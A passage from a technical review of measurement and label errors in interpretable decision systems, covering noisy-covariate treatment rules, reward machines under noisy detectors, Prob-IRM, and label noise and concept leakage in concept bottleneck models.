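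Carroll and colleagues are more optimistic. Their method covers training data from several laboratories and new cases measured at another, if researchers can estimate how large the errors are in each place, for example by measuring each person twice. If they cannot estimate the errors in the new measurements, the problem has no solution, however much old data they have. If many old cases have the same kind of error as the new ones, but researchers cannot estimate the error distributions well, Carroll and colleagues suggest discarding the other old cases and running an ordinary regression on those that match.

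For a fleet of robots with two types of camera, this would mean learning a separate rule from each type's records. That would not have been enough for the move to the second warehouse. Carroll and colleagues assume that the true values have the same distribution in old and new cases and that only the errors differ. In the move, the detector's errors stayed the same, but spills were no longer associated with location.

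### Treatment rules based on noisy measurements

The robot's problem has a close counterpart in medical treatment rules, which assign a treatment based on a patient's measurements. Researchers usually estimate such a rule by splitting the expected outcome into a part that does not depend on treatment and a part that treatment adds. If the added part is ψ₀ + ψ₁X, where X is the true value of some measurement, the rule is to treat whenever this sum is positive. Noise in the measurement biases the estimates of ψ₀ and ψ₁, which moves the cut-off for treatment.

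In *Measurement error and precision medicine*, Spicker and Wallace (2019) examined this problem in a standard regression method for estimating treatment rules. They corrected for it with regression calibration, which replaces each noisy measurement with an estimate of the true value. In *Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Replicated Observations Available for Error-prone Covariates*, Liu and He (2024) applied the same correction to Q-learning, which estimates the expected outcome of each available treatment.

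In one of Liu and He's simulations, the patients' true values averaged 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and treatment helped only those below 0.5. With a single measurement whose noise had a standard deviation of 0.9, the uncorrected estimates implied treating only patients who measured below about 0.09. This lower cut-off is right for that measurement. A patient who measures 0.3, for example, probably has a true value closer to the average, at about 0.6, and would be better off without the treatment.

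Liu and He then applied the rules to 5,000 new simulated patients, who each faced two treatment decisions. When the new patients' measurements were also noisy, averaged over two or three readings, correction changed accuracy by no more than a tenth of a percentage point at any of the nine combinations of noise levels. At the highest noise level, both rules chose the better treatment at the second decision for 84.7% of patients. When the true values were available, the corrected rule did so for 98.4% and the uncorrected rule for 93.7%. The corrected rule got both decisions right for 96.0% of patients, and the uncorrected rule for 87.7%. The lack of gain with noisy measurements fits Carroll and colleagues' argument, because those measurements had the same kind of error as the ones used to fit the rules.

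The tie occurs because, in a linear rule, regression calibration pulls each measurement towards the average and increases the estimated effect to match, so the same patients end up on each side of the cut-off. For patients with noisy measurements, Liu and He's claim that correction improved accuracy in all their scenarios is true only in comparison with a rule based on a single measurement, which was right for 79.9% of patients at the second decision. Averaging the measurements without correction gave the same improvement.

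Correction can still change what researchers conclude about who benefits. Both pairs of researchers reanalysed STAR\*D, a large American trial of depression treatments. They treated clinicians' and patients' ratings of how severe the depression was as repeated noisy measurements of the same thing.

Liu and He asked whether severity and the patient's wish to switch treatments should influence the choice of a common type of antidepressant. For the 377 patients who reached the second stage, an analysis using the patients' own ratings would support considering both. After correction for error in those ratings, the estimate for severity fell from 0.94 (95% interval 0.04 to 1.84) to 0.70 (−0.56 to 1.97) and was no longer significant. The estimate for the wish to switch fell from 0.62 to 0.40 and also lost significance, although the researchers treated that variable as free of error.

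These results are weaker evidence for correction than they first appear. The clinicians' ratings showed no significant effect even without correction, so the finding already depended on whose ratings the researchers used. The wider interval shows that 377 patients with two imperfect ratings each are too few to determine whether severity is relevant to the choice of drug.

### Who chose the recorded actions

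Liu and He's simulations and the depression trial both assigned treatments at random. A company's robot records rarely come from random assignment, which is a problem for engineers who want to learn a rule from recorded costs instead of an expert's actions.

Suppose the records come from the expert who could see the floor. The expert never drove through a spill, so the recorded cost of driving on is zero for every combination of readings. A program that compared average costs would produce a rule that never slows the robot down. This rule is the worst in the table above, even though the recorded readings have the same errors as they will have in use, which is the usual condition for leaving errors uncorrected.

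The problem disappears if whoever chose the actions saw only the readings. *Quantitative Bias Analysis for a Misclassified Confounder* gives the example of a doctor deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant, who knows which sedatives a patient has on prescription but not which ones the patient buys over the counter. The doctor's decision can depend only on the incomplete record, so researchers studying the antidepressant's effect on hip fractures need to adjust only for that record. Likewise, engineers can learn from the records of a robot that acted only on its own readings, as long as it sometimes slowed and sometimes drove on for each combination of readings.

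### Keeping the probability apart from the rule

For the warehouse robot, the equivalent of regression calibration is to replace each reading with the probability of a spill given that reading and the location. The rule then becomes "slow if the probability of a spill is above 0.5". At the first site, this rule produces the same actions as the tree and therefore the same cost of 0.136. Similarly, correction did not change the choices for the noisily measured patients in Liu and He's study.

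The advantage is that location no longer appears in the rule and affects only the probability that a report is true. When the company moves the robot, engineers can re-estimate the four probabilities from a local validation sample without changing the rule, and the cost at the second site is then 0.150. If they keep the old probabilities, the robot will ignore the same reports as it did with the tree, and the cost will again be 0.184.

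## How errors build up over a sequence of decisions

The calculations so far assume that the robot takes one reading and makes one decision per situation. In practice, a robot reads the same floor many times as it approaches, and in many tasks it must also track what it has already done. Errors can then repeat, and a single error can affect every later decision.

### Repeated readings of the same floor

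Suppose the robot takes two camera frames of a patch of floor away from the wash station, and the detector reports a spill in both. After one report, the probability of a spill there is 0.36, so the robot should drive on. The effect of the second report depends on what causes the detector's errors.

Away from the station, 40 of 680 situations contain a spill, which is odds of 1 to 16. If the errors in the two frames are unrelated, each report of a spill multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Two reports give odds of 81 to 16, a probability of 0.84, and the robot should slow down. But if a shiny patch of floor caused the first false alarm, it will probably cause a second. In the extreme case where every error repeats, the second report adds no information, and the probability stays at 0.36, as it was after one report. A robot that treated the errors as unrelated would then slow down, even though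 driving on has the lower expected loss.

Frames in which the detector reports no spill can mislead in the same way. Near the station, one such frame leaves a 10% chance of a spill. Three such frames would reduce that chance to about 0.1% if the detector's misses were unrelated, but it would stay at 10% if the detector always missed the same puddles.

Learned detectors tend to repeat their errors, because a neural network normally computes the same reading from the same image and similar readings from similar images. Most detectors probably make both random errors and persistent ones. Suppose that 5% of dry patches always trigger the robot's detector, 5% of spills never do, and the remaining errors are random. A majority vote over many frames would remove only the random errors, and adding more frames would not remove the rest. In 1,000 situations, the vote would flag 190 real spills and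 40 dry patches, so 83% of its alarms would be right, compared with 69% for a single frame.

### Tracking a task with a reward machine

Repeated errors do more damage when the robot has to remember what it has detected. Researchers often represent this memory as a reward machine, a small automaton whose states stand for stages of a task. Detected concepts move the automaton between states, and each move carries a reward. In a standard test, a simulated robot has to visit a coffee machine and then an office while avoiding decorations. The reward machine for this task has four states: no coffee yet, carrying coffee, finished and failed.

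A person can read such an automaton at a glance. In the experiments below, though, a neural network usually chooses the robot's movements from its observations and the automaton's state, so only the policy's record of progress is readable.

The robot can always work out which state the automaton is in if its detectors are perfect, but imperfect detectors leave that state hidden. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, proved that the task is then equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of acting when observations reveal only part of the situation. Here, the hidden part includes both the automaton's state and the world's.

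They also proved that changing the detector does not change what the best policy would do. The policy already has the observations from which the detector computes its readings, so a good detector only makes the best policy easier to learn. This result does not apply to a policy that receives only the readings, as in the pure two-part design, because such a policy cannot recover what the detector leaves out.

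### Three ways to estimate the automaton's state

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a mining robot that has to dig up gold and carry it to a depot. The robot cannot reliably tell gold from worthless iron pyrite, but it has an estimated probability of gold for each cell of its map.

The simplest way to track progress is to treat the more likely reading as true. One cell has an estimated 0.6 probability of containing gold but contains pyrite. Once the robot digs there, the automaton moves to "has gold", and no later reading moves it back.

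A second method, independent belief updating, keeps a probability for each state of the automaton. Suppose the robot digs in a cell with a 0.3 probability of gold. The method moves 0.3 of the probability to "has gold" and leaves 0.7 on "no gold". If the robot digs in the same cell again, the method moves 30% of the remaining 0.7, which brings "has gold" to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. After k digs, the probability left on "no gold" is 0.7ᵏ, so the probability of having gold is

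1 − 0.7ᵏ.

This is 0.66 after three digs, 0.83 after five and 0.97 after ten. But the cell either contains gold or does not, so the correct probability is 0.3 however often the robot digs there. The formula would be right if the robot dug in k different cells whose contents were unrelated.

A better detector does not always solve this. Li and colleagues give an example with two equally likely versions of the world, one in which an event happens at the start and one in which it never happens. After an uninformative first observation, the method correctly gives a probability of 0.5 that the event has happened. The next observation shows that the robot is in the version where it never happens, so the probability should fall to 0. But the method moves probability only along the automaton's paths, and none leads back from "event has happened", so the estimate stays at 0.5 or above whatever the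 detector reports.

The third method trains a network to predict the automaton's state directly from the whole history of observations. Such a network can learn that repeated digs in one cell are a single piece of evidence. For the small mining task, Li and colleagues did not need a network and ignored every dig in a cell after the first. The network method needs many training histories labelled with the automaton's true state. They used 2,000 labelled episodes for each of their larger tasks, and a new automaton would need a new network.

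### How the errors changed behaviour

The researchers trained policies with each method and described what they did.

| Task | Treating the likeliest reading as true | Independent belief updating | Predicting the state directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Digs up pyrite and heads for the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several different cells |
| Traffic light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
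| Kitchen | Goes in and does the chores | Wanders around outside | Goes in and does the chores |

In the traffic task, a vehicle has to fetch a package and bring it home, and the penalty for running a red light comes only at the end. The vehicle's camera faces forward, so it cannot see the light while reversing. The light is red less than half the time, so "not red" is more likely. A policy that therefore assumes the light is not red records no violation when it reverses through the junction.

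The kitchen robot has three chores, each with a one-in-three chance of being done already. It gets no information about them until it enters the kitchen, but independent updating counts every step outside as a fresh one-in-three chance. After t steps, the estimated probability that any given chore is done is therefore 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. After ten steps this estimate is 98%, so the robot has no incentive to go in. The true probability that all three chores are done is still 1/27, or about 4%.

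Treating the most likely reading as true works well in the kitchen, even though the resulting estimate is also inaccurate. The estimate lists every chore as undone, so the robot goes inside, where it can check. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a policy's record of its progress is right. All these policies received the true rewards during training, so correct rewards did not prevent the bad behaviour either.

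A policy can also act in ways that reduce its own detection errors. In a fourth task, a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour, and the readings were least certain near the distance at which a touch counted. All three methods still produced good policies in this task. Li and colleagues think the policies avoided the uncertain readings by driving closer. Predicting the state directly was the only method that worked well in all four tasks, and it performed about as well as a policy that had the true labels.

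Newer work applies the same ideas to vision-language models, which answer questions about images and can serve as ready-made detectors. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception* (Azran and Keren, 2026) describes a kitchen robot that asks such a model whether the top shelf is clear. If the robot treats a 60% probability of "yes" as certain, it may put the milk there and knock a hidden jar to the floor, even though the model gives a 95% probability that the bottom shelf is clear.

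Azran and Keren's method instead keeps the smallest set of possible situations whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, so that the robot can plan for all of them. It multiplies the probabilities of separate concepts as if they were independent, then removes impossible combinations, such as the same item being on the counter and in the fridge. They acknowledge that the concepts are probably not independent in practice. The method also uses one observation at a time, so it does not address errors that repeat across frames.

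*RM-VLM* (2026) tracks the state of a reward machine with a vision-language model as the detector. It updates the probability of each state using the detector's true and false positive rates and physical constraints on the order of events. The constraints can rule out impossible histories, but the error rates alone do not show whether two errors have the same cause, which determines how much a second reading should count.

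### Learning the automaton from noisy readings

In the mining, traffic and kitchen tasks, the researchers supplied a correct automaton. If engineers learn the automaton from data instead, detector errors can distort it, much as they distorted the weights of the linear policy. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) present Prob-IRM, a method for learning the automaton from noisy data. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version that covered only grid worlds.

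The method starts from posteriors because even an excellent sensor can produce many false alarms. The researchers give the example of a coffee sensor with sensitivity and specificity of 0.99, on a map where 2 of 108 cells contain a coffee machine. In 10,800 readings spread evenly over the map, the sensor would raise 198 true alarms and 106 false ones, so only about 65% of its alarms would be correct.

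Prob-IRM then works as follows.

1. It converts each reading to a posterior with Bayes' rule.
2. For each recorded episode, it draws ten possible histories. At every step, it includes each concept at random according to its posterior, so a concept with a posterior of 0.65 appears in about 65% of the draws.
3. A logic-based learning program searches for the automaton with the lowest score, which is the automaton's length plus a penalty for each history it fails to explain. Histories that come up often have larger penalties, so the program can leave a rare one unexplained if it would take a more complicated automaton to fit it.
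4. When an episode ends, the method compares the automaton's estimate with the actual outcome, which is success, failure or neither. If the automaton has typically given the actual outcome a probability below about 55%, the program learns a new automaton and keeps it if its score is better.

The last step assumes that the robot always receives the correct outcome of an episode. In a warehouse, a person or another reliable system would have to check it.

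Parac and colleagues tested three noise levels, at which an alarm was right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. These figures are posteriors, and they require very good sensors. On the map in the example, an alarm is right 80% of the time only if sensitivity and specificity are about 99.5%. The warehouse detector, whose alarms are right 69% of the time, is noisier than any sensor in the main tests. Those tests added noise only to the sensor for the first event in each task, except in the task where the robot could collect coffee and mail in either order, which had two noisy sensors.

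Prob-IRM performed about as well as a handwritten automaton on the coffee task and the coffee-and-mail task at all three noise levels, though it took longer to train. On a harder task, visiting four locations in order, it succeeded at the 100% and 90% levels but did worse at 80% because of one difficult set of maps. An older method that treats every reading as true solved all three tasks without noise but did much worse with noise. Prob-IRM also solved three other tasks, with moving coloured balls in a continuous space, at every noise level.

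With alarms that were right 80% of the time, robots could learn to visit up to three locations in order, but performance began to worsen at four and dropped sharply at five. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of clean examples. If each real visit has a 0.8 chance of appearing in a sampled history, all three visits appear in 51% of samples, but all five appear in only 33%, before counting false alarms.

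A learned automaton may describe the task poorly even when it performs well. When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned automaton outperformed the correct handwritten one. With the handwritten automaton, small false-alarm probabilities added up over the steps until the robot ended some episodes too early. The learned automaton moved probability towards the finished state more slowly. As with the wash station, the best rule for using noisy readings differed from the rule that correctly described the world.

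The learned automaton can also leave out a necessary step. Suppose the robot can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine. Every successful history then includes both places, and the shortest automaton that fits these histories requires only reaching the office. A person reading it would conclude that the coffee does not matter.

Prob-IRM still has the problem of repeated readings because it uses independent updating to track the automaton's state. If the robot stays beside the coffee machine and the sensor gives the same reading each time, the probability of having coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96 with no new information. Parac and colleagues report that the problem had minimal practical impact in their experiments.

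Those experiments mostly used simulated sensors with fixed error rates. In one test, the researchers replaced these sensors with trained classifiers, whose errors varied by concept and included both false alarms and misses. Prob-IRM was then only slightly worse than the handwritten automaton, but neither performed well. The test does not show how much of the loss came from repeated errors and how much from the classifiers' lower accuracy.

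*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) learns the detectors as well as the automaton, without any predefined events. This removes the need for labelled concepts, but a person then has to work out what each learned event means before the automaton can serve as an explanation.

### Choosing which concepts to read

Designers can also limit the damage by choosing concepts carefully. Raman and colleagues reason that a policy needs concepts that separate situations requiring different actions. They define the distance between two situations as the largest difference, over all possible actions, in the long-run reward from taking that action and then following the best policy. The abstraction error, ε, is the largest distance between any two situations that produce identical readings.

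They then apply an earlier theorem about grouping situations together. Compared with the best policy that can distinguish every situation, the best policy over the readings loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that a reward loses with each step of delay. For example, with γ = 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90% as much. Roughly 1/(1 − γ) future steps matter, so the bound grows with the square of the time horizon. It is 200ε when γ is 0.9 and 20,000ε when γ is 0.99.

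The bound is too loose to be much use for the warehouse robot. If the penalty at each step is between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, no policy can lose more than 10 in total, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.05. But when the detectors miss a spill, they give the same readings as for a dry floor in the same part of the building. The penalty for driving on is 1 if there is a spill and 0 if the floor is dry, so ε is at least 1. The bound is better suited to comparing sets of concepts than to predicting how much a policy will lose.

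Raman and colleagues prove that badly placed errors can defeat any choice of concepts. They take the two situations that are furthest apart and, for every chosen concept that differs between them, let the detector make an error in one of the two. The detectors then give identical readings in both situations, and ε has its largest possible value. Each detector needs to be wrong in only one situation, so this can happen even when every detector is very accurate.

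The researchers conclude that any method of choosing concepts will perform poorly under such errors, but their proof does not establish a claim that strong. The robot's average loss may be small if it rarely meets the confused situation.

For less adversarial errors, their method chooses a fixed number of concepts so that situations with the same readings are as close together as possible. A variant accounts for each detector's accuracy and assumes the errors are independent. With imperfect detectors, the two versions matched or beat simpler ways of choosing concepts in all four environments tested.

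Both the accuracy of the detectors and the number of concepts limited performance. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the reward reached at most 43 out of 100 with 85% accurate detectors, and at most 38 with only two concepts. The policy earns nothing after the pole falls, so accuracy matters over many consecutive readings. If errors were independent, detectors would get ten readings in a row right about 20% of the time at 85% accuracy and 60% of the time at 95%. The accuracy needed varies by task. Detectors with 95% accuracy were enough for a reward of 93 in MiniGrid, a set of grid-world puzzles, but not for near-optimal play in the video game Pong.

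Raman and colleagues also simulated a person correcting a random half of the concepts while the policy was running. After correction, their chosen concepts gave 40% more reward than the alternatives in CartPole and 87% more in MiniGrid, but only 4% more in Pong and 0.5% more in Boxing, another video game. In CartPole, correcting half of the concepts raised the reward by only 7% over no correction, while correcting three quarters raised it by 30%.

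The variant that accounts for detector accuracy sometimes did worse after corrections, because it had chosen concepts to suit the detectors' original error rates. The decision tree had the same problem when better cameras or a supervisor removed the errors it was fitted to. Raman and colleagues' proof that well-chosen concepts benefit more from correction assumes that the better of two sets of concepts stays better at every level of accuracy. Their results in Pong seem to contradict that assumption, since their method did poorly with perfect detectors but well with imperfect ones.

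### When the policy changes what the detector meets

A detector's error rate depends on the situations it encounters, and the policy partly determines those. A robot that is just starting to learn may never leave the first room. If engineers train the detector only on images from that room, the detector may fail once the policy improves and the robot reaches the next room.

*LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by alternating between training the detector on a small number of labelled images and using it to improve the policy, which then collects new images. The method also avoids labelling long runs of nearly identical frames and prioritizes images on which several detectors disagree. In an image-based version of CartPole, the policy trained with the full method earned the maximum reward. When the researchers collected all the labels in a single round, the policy earned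 only 53% of the maximum, and the detector's mean squared error was 0.08 instead of 0.02.

These results used accurate labels. Ye and colleagues also tried labels from GPT-4o, a vision-language model released in 2024. The resulting policies reached 83% of the maximum reward in DoorKey, a puzzle about unlocking a door, and 88% in a task with moving obstacles, but less than 25% in the other three environments. The hard cases involved continuous quantities such as speed, or concepts with hundreds of possible values.

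The trained detectors largely reproduced the errors in their labels. In DoorKey, GPT-4o mislabelled 30% of the concepts and the detector got 31% wrong. In the obstacle task, both figures were 13%. Collecting more labels from GPT-4o did not reliably help, and in some environments both the reward and the detector's error rate fluctuated as the number of labels grew. In DoorKey, the policy earned most of the available reward even though almost a third of the concept values it received were wrong.

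*CDE* (2025) handles unreliable labels by using a vision-language model's output as a noisy training signal instead of having the policy act on it directly. This partly protects the policy from the model's mistakes, but it also makes the policy harder to correct, because a supervisor can no longer change an action by overwriting a wrong reading.

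## How detectors acquire errors: noisy training labels and leaked information

Wrong labels can teach a detector to repeat them, and can also distort the rule, because engineers often fit the rule to the same labels. Even when every label is right, training can create errors if it rewards the detector for helping the rule reach the right answer. In both cases, the detector's accuracy is a poor measure of the damage.

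### Random mistakes in the labels

In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) deliberately corrupted the labels of two standard image collections. One has photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes/no concepts, and the other has 50 kinds of animal with 85 concepts. They flipped each concept label with a fixed probability, then used the noisy labels to train a detector and, separately, a linear rule. The results for the bird collection follow.

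| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy with every reading corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

At 40% noise, concept accuracy fell by 11 percentage points and species accuracy by 70. On the animal dataset, the same noise lowered concept accuracy from 78.5% to 75.3% and task accuracy from 86.5% to 41.9%. Wrong species labels did little harm by comparison, and flipping both kinds of label was hardly worse than flipping the concept labels alone.

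Noise causes far more errors in some concepts than in others, which the average concept accuracy doesn't show. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if noise reduces its accuracy more than the average concept's. About 23% of the bird concepts were susceptible. At 40% noise, the detector was right about these concepts only 39.6% of the time, but right about the others 98.6% of the time. In 189 of the 200 species, the susceptible concepts included the five with the most influence on a rule trained without noise.

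Park and colleagues suspect that noise obscures rare concepts. Suppose a concept is present in 480 of 4,800 training images. Flipping 40% of the labels leaves 288 correct "present" labels and adds 1,728 false ones, so only 14% of the images labeled "present" show the concept. A detector that cannot find the pattern can still be right about most images by reporting "absent", but it will be wrong about the birds that the concept identifies. This would explain how accuracy on susceptible concepts could fall below 50%.

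The noise also distorted the rule's weights. By the one-concept formula for least squares, a weight fitted to those 4,800 labels would shrink to about 7% of its true size, small enough to be easily lost among chance patterns in the data. The formula is only a rough guide here because the bird rule is a classifier, but the rule's weights changed in a similar way. For Le Conte's sparrow, the most influential concepts kept roughly their original order at 20% noise. At 40%, "grey back" had almost no weight, and irrelevant concepts had some of the largest weights.

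The last column of the table separates damage to the readings from damage to the rule, because any mistakes that remain when every reading is correct must come from the rule. At 20% noise the rule was nearly intact, so most of the lost accuracy was due to wrong readings. At 40%, a person who corrected all 112 readings would still get the wrong species almost half the time, which is worse than the cleanly trained model did with no corrections.

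At 30% noise, sequential training, which fits the rule to the detector's readings instead of the labels, raised species accuracy from 23.3% to 47.0% with equally accurate detectors. This was probably because the readings were cleaner than the labels, since the detector was wrong about only 11% of concepts on new images. At 40% noise, sequential training reached 70.1% accuracy on the animals but only 6.1% on the birds.

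Consistent labelling mistakes can be much harder to notice. Park and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to label the concepts for each bird species. By their similarity measure, its labels matched the human ones only 21.8% of the time, yet a model trained on them identified 68.5% of birds correctly, more than the model trained with 10% random flips. ChatGPT labelled whole species, so a wrong label was probably wrong for every bird of that species, and the model could still use the labels to tell species apart. But its explanations would include features that the birds do not have.

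### Training that tolerates wrong labels

Park and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is sharpness-aware minimization. At each training step, it finds the small change to the network's parameters that would increase the loss most, then updates the network using the gradient at that point. This favours solutions that still work when the parameters shift slightly, and such solutions tend to depend less on memorizing individual wrong labels.

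On the birds, this raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2% at 20% noise and from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40%. It helped more with clean labels, raising accuracy from 74.3% to 79.0%, which means that much of the benefit did not come from countering noise. The animal results are better evidence that it protects against noise, because the gain grew from 1.3 points with clean labels to 4.7 points at 40% noise.

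The second remedy has a person correct the readings the detector is least certain about. At 20% noise, five such corrections per image raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 71.2%, while five random corrections raised it to only 56.2%. With both remedies and ten corrections, accuracy reached 85.1%. At 40% noise, the same combination reached only 12.4%, because correcting a few readings does not repair a damaged rule.

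In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that careful annotators cannot prevent every wrong label. Engineers usually crop training images at random, and a crop may remove the wing whose colour the label describes. Their method assumes only that a label is better than the network's own guess. For each concept, the method samples a guess from the network's current probabilities, and training moves the network towards the label only when the guess differs from it.

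Let p be the probability the network gives the labelled value. Ordinary training pulls the network towards the label with a strength proportional to 1 − p. With the new method, the guess differs from the label with probability 1 − p, so the average pull is proportional to (1 − p)². Wrong labels therefore distort the updates less, as Penaloza and colleagues prove.

However, the pull of correct labels shrinks too. If the network assigns 90% probability to the true label, the pull of a wrong label falls from 0.9 to 0.81, while that of a correct label falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The proof therefore does not show that wrong labels lose influence relative to correct ones, and the evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

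With the original bird labels, the method raised species accuracy from 75.3% to 80.0%. The researchers then flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels, flipping more where annotators had been less confident. Accuracy was 73.3% with ordinary training and 79.3% with the new method, so most of the advantage existed before they added noise. In separate tests with random flips, standard concept bottleneck models trained with the new method lost the least task accuracy.

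Penaloza and colleagues describe the network's outputs as approximating the posterior, but their formula suggests that engineers should be careful with them. Suppose the network cannot tell a group of images apart, and 90% of them are labeled "present". Ordinary training gives a probability of 0.9. The new method gives the value of p that satisfies 0.9(1 − p)² = 0.1p², which is 0.75. Both values give the same yes/no reading, but a robot that compares the probability with a threshold of 0.8 would act differently on them.

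### How a reading comes to carry other information

Joint training, which fits the detector and the rule together, seemed to withstand noisy labels best. At 40% noise, the jointly trained bird model in Park and colleagues' study still identified 50.1% of birds, but its concept accuracy was only 57.3%, compared with 85.4% for the separately trained detector. The jointly trained model evidently recognized species using information other than the named concepts. This problem, called leakage, can happen even when all the labels are correct.

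The expert in the earlier example slows for spills and also for loose packaging, which lies on a tenth of the dry floors. If "spill ahead" is the only concept and the detector gives it a probability of 0.95 for every spill and 0.05 for every dry floor, joint training could proceed as follows.

1. In 1,000 situations, the rule drives on over all 800 dry floors. The expert slowed on 80 of them because of packaging, so the rule gets 80 actions wrong.
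2. Training passes the penalty for these mistakes back through the rule to the detector. A higher spill reading on floors with packaging would reduce the penalty.
3. The penalty for wrong concept readings pushes the other way, but only weakly. For a dry floor with reading r, the usual penalty is −ln(1 − r). Raising the reading from 0.05 to 0.40 adds 0.46.
4. The rule changes to "slow if the reading is above 0.2" and now matches the expert every time.

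If each wrong action adds 1 to the loss, this change lowers the total loss whenever λ, the weight on the concept penalty, is below about 2.2. A smaller signal, such as raising the reading from 0.05 to 0.06, adds only 0.01 to the concept penalty, so it could lower the total loss at a much larger λ if the rule could respond to such a small difference.

A standard accuracy check would not reveal this error, because with a cut-off of 0.5 the detector classifies every spill and every dry floor correctly. But among dry floors, the reading is 0.40 where the expert slowed and 0.05 where the expert drove on. The error is differential because the reading predicts the expert's action even when the true concept is known.

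Leakage improves the robot's actions but makes its explanations worse. The explanation "The robot slowed because it detected a possible spill" is false if it actually slowed because of packaging. Corrections can also cause harm. If a supervisor sees a dry floor and changes the spill reading from 0.40 to 0, the robot loses its only sign of the packaging and drives into it.

Training the detector only on concept labels removes the direct reward for leakage, but the detector can still learn to use information other than the concept itself. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) gives the example of a wing detector that may use blue sky as evidence of wings if wings always appear against blue sky in the training images.

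### Yes/no readings and probabilities

Passing only yes/no readings to the rule makes leakage harder to hide. With a cut-off of 0.5, readings of 0.05 and 0.40 both become "no spill", so the rule treats them the same. The detector could still leak information about packaging by reporting a spill, but that would cause 80 false alarms in 1,000 situations, which engineers would see in a validation sample.

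Yes/no readings also discard useful information, such as the difference between a probable spill and an almost certain one. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026; a different Park from the label-noise study) compared probabilities with yes/no readings. On a collection of images in 100 categories, accuracy was 39.3% with probabilities and 38.0% with yes/no readings. On a similar collection with ten categories, it was 69.6% and 68.8%, and on the birds the difference was within the variation between training runs.

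The gap can be much larger when the concepts are poor predictors of the answer. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trained models to identify an object's shape from concepts such as its colour and size. Two variants that passed on yes/no readings were right about 24% of the time, compared with 99.9% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. All the models detected the concepts perfectly, so the extra 76 points came from information beyond the named concepts.

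### Why the bottleneck does not restrict information

Almudévar and colleagues argue that leakage is a flaw in the basic design. Training requires each reading to contain enough information to recover its concept, but doesn't prevent it from containing other information too. In principle, a single number could encode the whole image and still reveal whether the concept is present.

To measure leakage, they withheld some image features from the list of concepts. They then trained one classifier to predict a withheld feature from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the model's internal readings. The difference in the classifiers' performance measures how much information the readings add to the concepts. On computer-generated images of simple shapes, the readings of an ordinary concept bottleneck model removed 18% of the uncertainty about withheld features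 that were relevant to the task, and 21% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task. Training for task accuracy is therefore not the only source of leakage.

Their remedy adds a penalty that pulls each internal reading towards a fixed value, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. It also adds random noise, which makes small deviations from those values harder to exploit. The strictest version removed all the leakage they measured on the computer-generated shapes, but it barely helped on the ten-category photographs, where it reduced the figure from 18.5% to 17.6%.

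Removing leakage can lower accuracy. In the object-shape task, the strictest version's accuracy was 24.9%, close to that of the models with yes/no readings. On the birds, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%, although part of that loss may come from slightly worse concept detection. Some designers accept leakage for this reason. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) note in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* that some concept-based models pass on extra information from the input, which makes them more accurate but less transparent.

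Leakage also changed how models responded to human corrections. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts could increase ordinary models' errors, much as correcting the spill reading sent the robot into the packaging. Their own models improved more with corrections, except on the animal images, where there was little leakage to remove and all the models performed about equally well.

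### Swapping detectors between models

If "red" means the same thing in two models, the rule from one should work with the detector from the other. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested this by jointly training five models from different random starting points, then pairing each detector with the rules from the other four.

They also varied λ on computer-generated images of coloured shapes. The models had ten concepts and sorted the images into five classes, so random guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

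| Weight on the concept penalty (λ) | Accuracy with the detector's own rule | Accuracy with another model's rule | Readings that match the true concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

When λ was small, each detector's readings came to carry a meaning that its rule could use but that differed from the named concept. The detectors and rules together solved the task almost perfectly, but the readings matched the named concepts only slightly more often than coin tosses would.

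On the birds, with λ = 1, swapping lowered average accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.2%. This suggests that the detectors used largely the same code, but that code could still be wrong. If every detector learned to recognize wings by the blue sky, swapping them would not reveal the error. Averages can also hide disagreement about a single image. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, the five detectors gave probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99 that its legs were grey. The model then misidentified it as a shiny cowbird, another black bird.

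To discourage private codes, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained one detector with five rules at once. For each rule, they set a random fifth of the readings to zero so that no rule could depend on a single reading. At λ = 0.1, this method raised accuracy after a swap from 26.1% to 48.6%. Adding a penalty for relying on poorly detected concepts raised it to 50.5%. But only 62% of the readings matched the true concepts, so most of the problem remained.

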